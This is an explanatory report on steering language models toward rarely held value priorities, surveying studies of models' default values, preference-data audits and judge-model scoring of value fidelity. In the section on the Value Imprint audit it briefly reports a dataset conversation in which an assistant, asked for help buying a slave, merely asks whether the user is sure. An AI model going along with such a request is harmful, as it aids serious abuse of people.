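# Steering Language Models Toward Underrepresented Values: Why Rare Priorities Are Hard to Reach and How the Gap Is Measured

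## What does it mean to steer a model toward a rare value priority?

Steering a language model means changing which values its answers express. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, and companies train the ones behind chatbots to give answers that most people will find acceptable. That works well for questions of fact but less well for advice, where a good answer depends on what the person asking cares about. A model can adapt its advice if someone supplies that person's priorities, but in tests so far, the advice has fitted people who put care for others first better than people who put power or personal success first.

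Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I've been offered a job that pays much more than my current one, but the hours would cut into the time I spend looking after my sick father. Should I take it?" Two people with opposite priorities could send this exact message. One ranks success and status at the top and care for the people close to them near the bottom, while the other ranks them in reverse.

A faithful answer to the first person would treat the job as the main concern, including where it leads, what the money makes possible, and how soon a similar offer might come. The father's care would still come up, but as something to arrange, perhaps with a paid carer. A faithful answer to the second person would focus first on the father, covering what he would lose and whether the employer might agree to shorter hours. The two answers will probably recommend different things, but they could agree.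 For example, the second person might do well to take the job because the salary would pay for a nurse. So the recommendation alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is faithful, and the weight given to each consideration matters more.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a similar case. The asker could take a six-month funded residency documenting street vendors, but also delivers medication to three older neighbours and helps with a sister's newborn twins. The person whose values were used for steering ranked achievement, independence and control of resources highest. The unsteered model recommended staying home, and did so again when given only the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Every version that received or was tuned to the person's values recommended the residency. One of those answers argued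 partly that new skills might later help the neighbourhood. A single response can't show whether that argument came from the model's usual emphasis on helping others or accurately reflected the moderate weight this person gave to being dependable.

### Values, preferences and opinions

Psychologists use "value" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, closely tied to feeling. They hold across situations, so someone who values honesty values it at work, in sport and among friends. People use values as standards for judging actions and people, and they rank them by importance. A value priority is the importance someone gives to one value relative to the others, and a value profile lists all the values with a score or rank for each.

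A preference is a choice among particular options, such as one job over another. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences, which can shift with the context, from values, which are lasting priorities that explain why someone makes a given choice. An opinion is a judgment on a specific matter, such as whether employers should have to grant leave to carers.

Inferring values from opinions is risky because different values can lead to the same opinion. Schwartz gives the example of survey respondents who choose protecting free speech as their country's most important goal. Most of them presumably care about openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might choose it too. Answers to questions about specific issues can also reflect temporary conditions. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating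 more jobs" in a well-known four-item survey of values, the number of people classed as materialist changed substantially.

The argument for steering by values is that a value profile should carry over to questions the person has never faced, while a record of their past choices covers only the situations in which they made them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on this argument. They want the priorities in the response to match the user's, and they don't try to predict what the user would decide.

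### The Schwartz circle

Most research on steering models by values takes its list of values from Schwartz's theory, which derives ten basic values from three needs that every society has to meet: biological needs, coordination between people, and the group's survival. A later version of the theory divides the same range of values into 19. The table follows *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021).

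| Higher-order group | Basic value | Central goal | Subdivisions in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | None |
| Openness to change, bordering self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | None |
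| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | None |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
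| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Two border values complete the 19: face (protecting one's public image), between power and security, and humility, between conservation and self-transcendence.

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, which closes at the top where universalism meets self-direction. Neighbours are compatible because one action can serve both. Someone who works for personal success usually gains position and influence, so achievement is next to power. Opposites conflict because pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Time spent getting ahead can't be spent helping someone in need, so achievement is opposite benevolence. The job question involves exactly this conflict. On the other axis, pursuing novelty tends to undermine custom, so stimulation is opposite tradition.

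Because the values form a continuum, anything related to one of them tends to relate to the rest in a regular way. Religiosity, for example, is most strongly associated with tradition, and the association weakens step by step in both directions around the circle until it reaches hedonism. If a model's text follows the same circle, steering it toward achievement should also raise power and lower benevolence, even if that isn't intended. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on this effect when they steer toward only two values at a time and expect neighbouring values to shift too.

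Studies of people provide a lot of evidence for the circle. Schwartz reports the basic structure in samples from 67 nations. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the questionnaire for the 19-value version on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Chinese version measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 participants. These findings don't guarantee that text written by a model has the same structure.

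### From a questionnaire to a profile

Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes what matters to a person without using the word "value", such as "Being very successful is important to her". Respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The current version has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values, and the average of the three is the raw score for that value, from 1 to 6.

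Raw scores mislead when researchers compare people, because some respondents rate almost everything as important and others stay near the middle of the scale. Centring corrects for this by subtracting each person's overall average from each of their scores. Suppose Ana averages 5.2 across the questionnaire and 5.0 on achievement, while Ben averages 3.6 overall and 4.6 on achievement. Ana's raw achievement score is higher, but after centring hers is −0.2 and Ben's is +1.0, so achievement is slightly below average among her values and a leading priority for him. Schwartz considers this kind of correction critical because, in his view, behaviour follows from trade-offs between values, not from how strongly someone endorses each one.

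Centring makes each person's scores balance around zero, so nobody scores high on everything. A request to put achievement first is therefore also a request to put something else lower. For the first person in the job example, a response that praises ambition and then gives equal room to family duty follows only half of the profile.

These profiles are self-reports, and people might claim values they aren't committed to. Schwartz answers that the scores relate in the expected ways to behaviour, including how people vote and which occupations they choose, and that in studies from Finland and Israel, people more inclined to present themselves favourably did not give values higher ratings. This is decent support for using the profiles as targets, though it bears more on patterns across many people than on the accuracy of any one profile.

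### How a model acquires its defaults

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve each prediction. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text in almost any voice, but it follows instructions poorly. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on sample requests paired with good answers, and it learns to respond as an assistant. In preference training, which comes next, raters, who may be people or other models, compare two or more responses to the same request and mark the best one. Training on these comparisons, called preference data, makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones raters chose. It usually also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point,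 called the reference model.

A trained model has a default profile, which is the set of values its answers express when nobody has requested any. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that preference training produces a single policy for all users, built on one central notion of a good response. The later stages of training also seem to make models less flexible. In a doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that pretrained models are better at taking on varied human judgments than the instruction-tuned models made from them, although the instruction-tuned models are otherwise much easier to use.

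### Three ways to steer

The simplest way to steer a model is for the user or developer to write the priorities into the prompt, either as a full profile or as the few values that bear on the question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's more focused prompt names up to two relevant values to put first and up to two to put lower. Prompting does not change the model itself, so it also works on models available only through a company's service.

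Activation steering changes a model's computation as it writes. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses a value and one that doesn't, and find the direction in which the activations differ. Adding that direction to the activations as the model writes pushes the output toward the value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did this at layers 15 to 21 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published, using a separate direction for each value at each layer.

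An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one for each of the 19 values, using roughly 137 pairs of responses per value, with the response expressing that value marked as preferred. This is preference training on a small scale, with a chosen value in place of the raters' general taste. Both methods need access to the model's internals and can be used together with a prompt.

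### Steerable pluralism and its neighbours

Researchers discuss this aim as part of pluralistic alignment, which covers several ways for a model to handle disagreement among people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the definitions that most later work uses. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes, which can be values, schools of thought or cultures, if it faithfully reflects any one of them in its response to a question when given that attribute.

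They distinguish this from Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. If asked about the job, it would present the case for accepting, the case for declining, and any reasonable positions in between. Distributional pluralism means matching the distribution of answers in a population. If 60 per cent of a country's adults would take the job, a model asked the question many times should favour taking it in about 60 per cent of its answers.

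The three kinds of pluralism serve someone with an unusual priority very differently. If 2 per cent of a population would reason as this person does, a perfectly calibrated distributional model produces that reasoning in 2 per cent of its answers, which meets the distributional standard but is nearly useless to the person asking. An Overton-style answer gives their view one paragraph among several. Only steerable pluralism aims to give them an answer written from their point of view.

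The important word in the definition is "faithfully". In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) insist that steering be judged by fidelity to the requested condition. A changed output is not enough, because a model can react strongly to a label by falling back on a stereotype. Steering gain measures how far a score moves from the default, while fidelity measures how closely the values in the steered response match the requested profile. A model that starts far from the profile can show a large gain and still not match it, whereas little gain is needed if the model starts close. Kim and colleagues set a stricter standard by requesting each value at a stated intensity, so expressing a value too strongly also counts as a failure.

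*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts tailoring answers to one individual as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, since predicting one user well doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. They are right about that, but the classification matters little for the job question, where the target is a profile and the test is whether the response matches it, however many people hold that profile.

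A low score on that test may reflect a deliberate limit rather than a fault. Sorensen and colleagues expect developers to rule out some attributes, such as hate speech. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, following Schwartz, treat none of the 19 values as good or bad in itself. Someone who ranks power first can reasonably expect career advice that reflects that priority, but not advice on how to dominate a spouse. A model might fall short in both cases, and a fidelity score alone can't show that the first is a defect and the second an intended limit.

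### What "rare" can mean

Writers on this subject call values rare or underrepresented in at least five senses:

- Rare in training text: few of the passages in the pretraining data express the value or argue from it.
- Rare in preference data: few of the compared responses express it, or many do but raters seldom choose them. A value can turn up often in these records and nearly always lose.
- Low in the default profile: the model's answers give it little weight when nobody asks for it.
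- Uncommon among people: the average person ranks it low, or few people rank it first.
- Rare as a combination: many people hold each value, but few hold them together.

In the job example these could easily differ. Writing about ambition and success is plentiful, so achievement is probably not rare in training text. But raters comparing two answers about a sick father may still favour the one that puts him first. Achievement would then usually lose in the preference data for questions like this, and the resulting model would give it low priority by default. A third person might rank both achievement and benevolence at the very top. Neither value is unusual alone, but they lie across the circle from each other, so the pair should be uncommon, and an answer that serves both is harder to write than an answer that serves just one.

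Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average value rankings from representative or near-representative samples in 13 nations, and from teachers and students in more than 50. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, while power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. If rarity among people made a priority hard to steer a model toward, tradition and power should both be hard to reach and self-direction should be easy.

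Poole and Jahanbakhsh, by contrast, found that model responses matched the values of people who put tradition first more closely than those of people who put self-direction first. They chose eight survey respondents for each of the 19 values, all of whom ranked that value highest, so common and uncommon types counted equally. They then measured how well the order of values in each response agreed with the person's own, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. With their strongest method on Llama, tradition-first profiles scored 0.59, while self-direction-first profiles scored 0.52 or 0.47, depending on which of that value's two subdivisions led. Power-first profiles scored 0.41 for dominance and 0.48 for resources. Tradition-first profiles also scored higher than self-direction-first ones on the two other models they tried, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

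The unsteered Llama model's answers fit this pattern better than popularity does. They agreed slightly with tradition-first people (0.19) and not at all with dominance-first people (−0.04). However, each figure reflects people's whole value ranking, and those who put tradition first will often share other priorities with the model, so the figures don't isolate agreement on tradition.

"Rare" has to be defined before the steerability gap can be interpreted. The gap is the fidelity a method reaches for common priorities minus the fidelity it reaches for rare ones. If priorities are classified by how highly people rank them, self-direction is common and tradition is rare, but the gap between them on Llama is negative, meaning that tradition is the easier one to steer toward. Tradition and dominance are both rare in this sense, since people on average rank both low, yet their fidelities differ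 by 0.18.

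## Which value priorities are rare in training data and in models' defaults?

Companies rarely publish the data behind their chatbots, so counts of the values in preference data come from public datasets. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited three. Anthropic's dataset contains pairs of conversations, and a rater marked the better one in each pair. OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons contains questions with competing answers. Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions and GPT-4's responses, so it reflects one model's output more than any rater's choices.

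The audit drew its own list of seven values from journals in philosophy, ethics and the social study of science. Five researchers read 6,501 records from Anthropic's data and gave each record one label. When all five labelled the same 200 records, their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A small language model trained on these labels then labelled all three datasets, about 410,000 records in total. In a human check of 500 of its labels, 84 per cent were correct.

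Knowledge, meaning learning for its own sake, accounted for 78 per cent of the WebGPT records, 67 per cent of Alpaca's and 34 per cent of Anthropic's. Information seeking, meaning finding something out for immediate use, accounted for 26 per cent of Alpaca's and 32 per cent of Anthropic's. Justice and the rights of people and animals came last in all three, with 0.04 per cent of WebGPT's records (about eight of nearly 20,000), 0.17 per cent of Alpaca's and 1.76 per cent of Anthropic's. The classifier may undercount justice somewhat, since the researchers themselves assigned that label to 3.12 per cent of their sample from Anthropic's data.

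These labels mostly describe what a conversation is about. One of the examples of justice is a request for help with buying a slave, and the assistant merely asks whether the user is sure. The audit therefore shows that few conversations are about justice, not that raters vote against it. Justice had the same 1.76 per cent share among the chosen and the rejected conversations in Anthropic's data, but this is weak evidence that raters were indifferent to it. The two conversations in a pair are the same up to the assistant's last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (word fragments) of each, so it was probably often given the same text twice. The list also has no category for power, achievement or tradition.

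Newer counts use different methods and point in a similar direction. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a keyword search of the reasons raters gave for their choices in HelpSteer 2, a more recent preference dataset. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 per cent of records and words related to ethics in 1.8 per cent, compared with 25.1 per cent for factual accuracy. In PRISM, a dataset whose participants also answered a survey about what they want from AI in general, the same search found fairness in 11.5 per cent of survey answers and ethics in 9.1 per cent. Keyword counts are crude, and different people wrote the two sets of texts, but a gap this large suggests that people care about some values they have little reason to mention when they compare two answers to an ordinary question.

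*Feedback Forensics* (2025) gives more direct evidence of what raters reward by measuring which traits make a response more likely to win, though these are traits of style and conduct rather than basic values. In data from "arena" sites, where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, raising ethical considerations or being less harmful gave a response roughly no advantage. Many people can also name the same value without agreeing on what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), another analysis of PRISM, argues that nearly everyone wants truthfulness but that people have quite different ideas about what makes something true.

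### When no response expresses the value

Recruiting more varied raters won't capture a rare value if none of the responses they choose from express it, and models usually write those responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about giving healing time. If the model produces only secular replies, every religious rater has to pick one of them, and the dataset records a preference for a secular reply each time.

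To find out how often this happens, they used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of about a hundred countries. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and inherited belief, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. They showed everyday chatbot requests to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four responses to each request: one from each end of a dimension, one balanced between them, and one that a Llama model had written by default.

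In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, a judge model scored almost all their answers as secular-rational and self-expressive, a combination that accounted for only 41 per cent of the human scores. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

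Preference datasets usually show a rater at most four responses at a time. When the researchers sampled sets of four from each model in the standard way, an average of 15 per cent of sets across models contained at least one traditional response, and 30 per cent contained at least one survival response. A rater who always preferred traditional responses could therefore choose one in only about one set out of seven.

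A second experiment kept PRISM's prompts but replaced the human choices with those of a judge model that always picked the response closer to one given value, such as traditional values. This simulated a perfectly consistent rater. The researchers then tried to teach two Llama models that value through examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and two forms of preference training. None of the four methods worked with the usual kind of responses, even when these came from 21 different models. After fine-tuning or preference training, the new model's answers beat the original's only about as often as chance would predict.

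The same training methods won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons after the researchers changed how the sets of responses were produced. They asked a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", without naming any value. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival response rose from 30 to 53 per cent. The model could therefore already write such responses, but it seldom did so unless asked for diverse values.

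The same judge model chose the training responses and graded the results, so the win rates don't show that religious users would be happier. The comparison between the two kinds of response sets is still sound, since the judge was the same for both. The researchers then used the more varied sets to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Neither of the two dimensions corresponds to power or achievement, so it is still unclear how often an ordinary set of responses includes one that puts personal success first.

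### What models put first when nobody asks

A model's default priorities are easiest to see when two values conflict and a response has to favour one. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, wrote 36 scenario templates around 12 pairs of opposed Schwartz values. In one, a country plans a dam that would secure its regional dominance but devastate its downstream neighbours' ecosystems, which sets power against universalism. A judge model scored how strongly each response expressed a value, and averaging the scores gives a ranking of the values. The table shows the rankings for two models given no instruction about values. Its last column gives the top three and bottom three values in the average ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found among people.

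| Value | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 3 | |
| Universalism | 2 | 1 | Top three |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | Top three |
| Self-direction | 4 | 4 | Top three |
| Conformity | 5 | 7 | |
| Tradition | 6 | 6 | Bottom three |
| Achievement | 7 | 8 | |
| Stimulation | 8 | 5 | Bottom three |
| Power | 9 | 10 | Bottom three |
| Hedonism | 10 | 9 | |

One of these models was made by an American company and the other by a Chinese one, yet their value rankings are very similar. Power and hedonism are the two lowest values in both, with achievement not far above them, and all three concern one's own interests. Universalism and benevolence rank near the top and power near the bottom for both the models and people. The clearest difference is hedonism, which people on average don't rank among their lowest three values. Tradition ranks in the middle for both models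 but low among people.

These ranks are somewhat uncertain. They don't show how far apart two values are, and the values weren't all compared with the same alternatives. Power was compared only with benevolence and universalism, which these models favour, so its rank doesn't show how it would compare with stimulation. The ranks also describe only the models' defaults, since explicit instructions moved each of the ten values to first place in both models.

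A model's default priorities also depend on how researchers ask about them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models a version of Schwartz's questionnaire and compared their answers with those they gave in the conflict scenarios, after centring both sets of scores. In the scenarios, tradition scored higher in all ten models, by an average of 0.78 points on the six-point scale, and benevolence by 0.64. Conformity scored lower by 0.99 and universalism by 0.53. Power scored lower in nine of the ten models, by an average of 0.38, so a questionnaire would probably overstate how open a model's advice is to power.

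### Where models sit among countries

In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey questionnaire and plotted them on the same two dimensions as the countries in the survey. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one of the models fell in the half of the plot where self-expression outweighs survival. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were further toward self-expression than Sweden, the most extreme country in that direction. None of the 25 reflected the values of Latin American or African countries.

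The exception was Talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931. It was more conservative and less secular than the other models, though still less traditional than the Latin American and African countries. This suggests that training text affects a model's defaults, but one model is weak evidence, and Talkie probably differs from commercial chatbots in other ways too.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites earlier research that is consistent with the general picture. In that work, which included participants from dozens of countries, GPT models answered a morality questionnaire more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. The agreement between The Economist's result and that of Zhang, Milli and colleagues is more informative, because one comes from survey answers and the other from ordinary chatbot replies.

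GPT-5.2 ranks security first, although survival responses are uncommon. The two measures overlap only partly, since security in Schwartz's sense includes social harmony. The conflict scenarios also test what a model chooses when given options, while everyday requests test what it brings up unprompted. The model often favours the secure option when a scenario offers it, but a request for travel tips doesn't raise security, and the reply seldom mentions it. This difference could also explain why tradition ranks sixth of ten in the scenarios but seldom appears in everyday answers.

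### How much defaults vary

The results so far might suggest one fixed profile that most models share. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, looks at variation instead. It covers 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages. For each conversation, a model marked which of 339 values Claude's responses expressed. A statistical method then found groups of values that tend to appear together and arranged them along four axes:

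- Deference or caution: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against harm.
- Warmth or rigor: encouragement, or accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: being open about uncertainty, or delivering a polished result.

Anthropic adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Of the three models, Opus 4.7 leaned most toward caution, at 0.24 standard deviations from the overall average, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 toward deference. The gap between them is modest: if conversations follow a bell curve along the axis from deference to caution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the models were the same.

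Claude's responses also varied by language. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of it. Anthropic doesn't yet know why, but suggests that training data is uneven across languages and that Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, in which case some of the variation might be desirable.

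According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes together capture only 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's expressed values that remained after adjusting for task, topic and user. The Decoder also points out that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked the labelling by hand and on 800 translated conversations but couldn't rule out some bias between languages.

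The study is also poorly suited to finding rare priorities, because its axes capture the values that vary most, and a value that Claude almost never expresses hardly varies. No axis has power, achievement or pleasure at one end, but this would be true whether Claude gives those values a small, steady weight or none.

### Rare in the data, or low by default?

Power ranks low both in models' defaults and among people. Hedonism also ranks low by default but is not especially unpopular among people, and the same is true, less strongly, of achievement. Tradition is unpopular on average and rare in the responses that models offer to raters, but it ranks near the middle when a scenario forces a choice. Justice is rare in the preference data that Obi and colleagues audited, but in Schwartz's scheme it is part of universalism, which ranks second in GPT-5.2 and first in Qwen3-Max.

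So the values that are scarce in the data aren't the same ones that models rank low by default, and scarcity alone can't explain the defaults. The comparison is rough, because justice is only part of universalism and the companies' own training data may contain far more about justice than the public datasets do. The mismatch could plausibly arise because a value can come up rarely but take priority almost every time it does, as justice should when someone asks for help with something cruel. Power might come up often but rarely take priority. Checking this would require counting how often each value takes priority when it is at stake and how often each appears in pretraining text, and none of these audits provides either count.

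## How is the value expressed in a response scored?

Suppose a model answers the question about the sick father with "Take the job, and use part of the raise to pay for a carer." Measuring fidelity requires one score for how strongly that advice expresses achievement and another for benevolence. Some researchers skip the advice and give the model a values questionnaire instead. Others have a judge model rate the advice on a scale, or rank it among texts whose value intensity they have already estimated.

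### Questionnaires put to the model

A model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to the advice it gives, although a questionnaire is easy to give and scores models on the same scale as people. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models both a questionnaire and a set of dilemmas, tradition scored on average 0.78 points higher in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire, and conformity scored 0.99 points lower. The two values are next to each other on the Schwartz circle, and the dilemmas set both against the same three values (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), so the choice of opposing values can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

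The wording of the questionnaire probably explains part of it. The prompt told each model to judge whether the values of the person in each portrait matched its own operating principles and the guidelines it was trained to follow. The tradition items include being devout and accepting one's portion in life, which hardly apply to a chatbot, while the conformity items include following rules when no one is watching and always being polite, which apply to nearly every chatbot. A model can therefore score low on tradition and high on conformity regardless of what it would say to someone thinking of dropping a family custom.

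The dilemmas aren't a neutral standard either, since a different set of scenarios might have favoured tradition less, but they do resemble what a user receives. Questionnaires are even less useful after steering, because a model told to put power first can give every power item a 6. That shows it understood the instruction, which is much easier than giving advice that follows from it.

### Rating the text directly

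Most studies of steering therefore score free text, usually with a judge model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate each response from 1 to 6 on all 19 values. They instructed the judge to ignore any mention of a value's name and to rate only the recommendation and the reasoning. Without that rule, a steered model could raise its score by stating that its advice "supports achievement".

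Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used the larger GPT-4o to assess one value at a time, with two scores. The similarity score, from 1 to 6, measures how much the text's author resembles someone who lives by the value. The valence score, from −2 to +2, measures whether the text defends or criticises the value. A text can score high on similarity but low on valence, as when a model plays a ruthless executive convincingly but treats the thirst for power as a vice.

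In direct rating, a score such as 4 has no fixed meaning. Kim and colleagues had several models score the same texts, 10,000 for each Schwartz value, from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). The scores for one text typically spanned 7 of the 20 points, and rewording the prompt changed a score by 3.6 points on average. With errors of that size, using a different model as the judge could change the result of a steering experiment.

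### Ranking against texts of known intensity

Models that give the same text different scores, such as a 4 and an 8, may still rank two texts in the same order. Kim and colleagues based the scorer in VALUEFLOW, their system for steering and measuring values, on this observation.

The researchers first built a database of anchor texts. For each of 32 values, which include rights and duties as well as Schwartz values, they gathered up to 10,000 short texts from existing collections of moral statements and arguments, with roughly equal numbers of supporting and opposing texts. Five models then compared the texts in pairs, with 30 comparisons built around each text. A statistical model converted the wins and losses into a strength for each text, which the researchers rescaled to run from −10 to 10. Under benevolence, "Rescuing people from concentration camps" scores +8.5, while an admission of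 not helping an old lady up scores −7.5. A panel of seven models checked whether the scores were plausible. If two or more objected to a score, people reviewed it, and the researchers averaged the human rating with the original score.

To score a new response, Kim and colleagues give it to a judge model with five anchors, one from each of five bands between −10 and 10. The judge ranks the six texts from most supportive of the value to most opposed. Kim and colleagues call each set of six a window and use three windows, sampling new anchors for each.

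They turn these rankings into a number with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks. Each text has a strength s, and the probability that the judge puts k texts in a particular order is

$$\Pr(\text{order}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \cdots + e^{s_k}}$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the text in place i. The first factor is the chance of picking the top text from all six, the second is the chance of picking the runner-up from the remaining five, and so on down the list. Stronger texts are more likely to go early, but a close pair can easily swap places.

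The anchors keep their database scores, so the response's strength is the only unknown, and the software searches for the strength that makes the observed rankings most probable. Suppose the anchors in one window score +8, +4, 0, −4 and −8, and the judge places the response between +4 and 0. The estimated strength is then about +2. Rankings in the other windows, which contain different anchors, narrow the estimate. A calibration curve specific to the value being measured converts the result to the reported score, from −10 to 10. The software also keeps the score within the range of the anchors the response was ranked against.

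Kim and colleagues fit each value separately, so +5 on power and +5 on benevolence aren't equal amounts. We can use the scores to tell whether one response expresses more power than another, but not whether a response expresses more power than benevolence, even though a value profile is a comparison between values.

The table gives their comparison of the two methods. The human labels come from ValueNet, a dataset of everyday situations marked for Schwartz values.

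| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between models scoring the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean distance between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips (one model scores the text as supporting the value, another as opposing it) | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
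| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking is clearly steadier, but the sign still flips in 29 per cent of cases, which is a lot even if many of those texts are close to neutral. Consistency also improved far more than accuracy, with variance falling by five-sixths while agreement with human labels rose by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Some of the consistency comes from the design, because fixed anchors hold every judge to the same scale whether or not the judge reads the response correctly. ValueNet also somewhat favours ranking as a test, since it supplied some of the texts in the database.

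A separate check with 25 human evaluators also supports the method. The database scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for single models. In 85.3 per cent of pairs, people agreed with the database about which text expressed a value more strongly. When people sorted texts into six bands of intensity, the scorer chose the same band 60.8 per cent of the time and was at most one band away 86.7 per cent of the time. All these figures combine results across values, so the scorer could handle one value badly without the overall figures showing it.

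Ranking is steadier, but it takes three calls to the judge for every value in every response. A full profile of 19 values therefore takes 57 calls, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rater needs one.

### Do the scores match what people read?

To test their rater on the kind of text it was meant for, Poole and Jahanbakhsh showed 51 people ten responses each, half unsteered and half steered by a prompt naming the values to put first. People rated how much each response emphasized six values, three relevant to the scenario and three not. The correlation between the rater's scores and these 3,060 human ratings was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It was 0.44 for unsteered responses and 0.51 for steered ones. This agreement is high enough to compare averages over thousands of responses, but too low to rely on the score of a single response.

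People also saw little change from steering. They gave the values that the prompt had targeted an average of 4.62 out of 6, compared with 4.44 for the corresponding values in unsteered responses, a rise of 0.19 points before rounding. Their ratings of the other values barely changed. Values with no bearing on the question still averaged 3.24, only about 1.4 points below the values the model was told to put first. The rise may be small partly because the scenarios already put the targeted values at stake, so any sensible answer has to discuss them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't report how much the judge's scores rose on these responses, which would show whether the judge exaggerates the effect of steering.

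Prompting was also the weakest of their three value-targeted methods on rank agreement. Nobody rated the values in responses produced with activation steering or adapters, so the highest fidelity figures depend on the judge alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that agreement should be at least as good for these methods because the signal is stronger. This is plausible, but they chose prompting partly to avoid the style changes that come with further training, and the adapters do change the style. GPT-4o wrote the full-length responses used to train the adapters, and a smaller model from the same family scored the results. The adapters might partly have learned the style that OpenAI's models associate with achievement.

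Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found closer agreement. Three undergraduates rated 150 responses from six models, and their similarity scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75, almost the same as with one another's (0.76). For valence, the figures were 0.74 and 0.76. The task was probably easier because each dilemma presents a choice between two opposed values and the response usually takes a side. Three students on the same course may also interpret responses more similarly than 51 members of the public. GPT-4o's scores also correlated at 0.87 with the models' own questionnaire ratings, but this is weak evidence because each questionnaire answer states how well the portrait fits.

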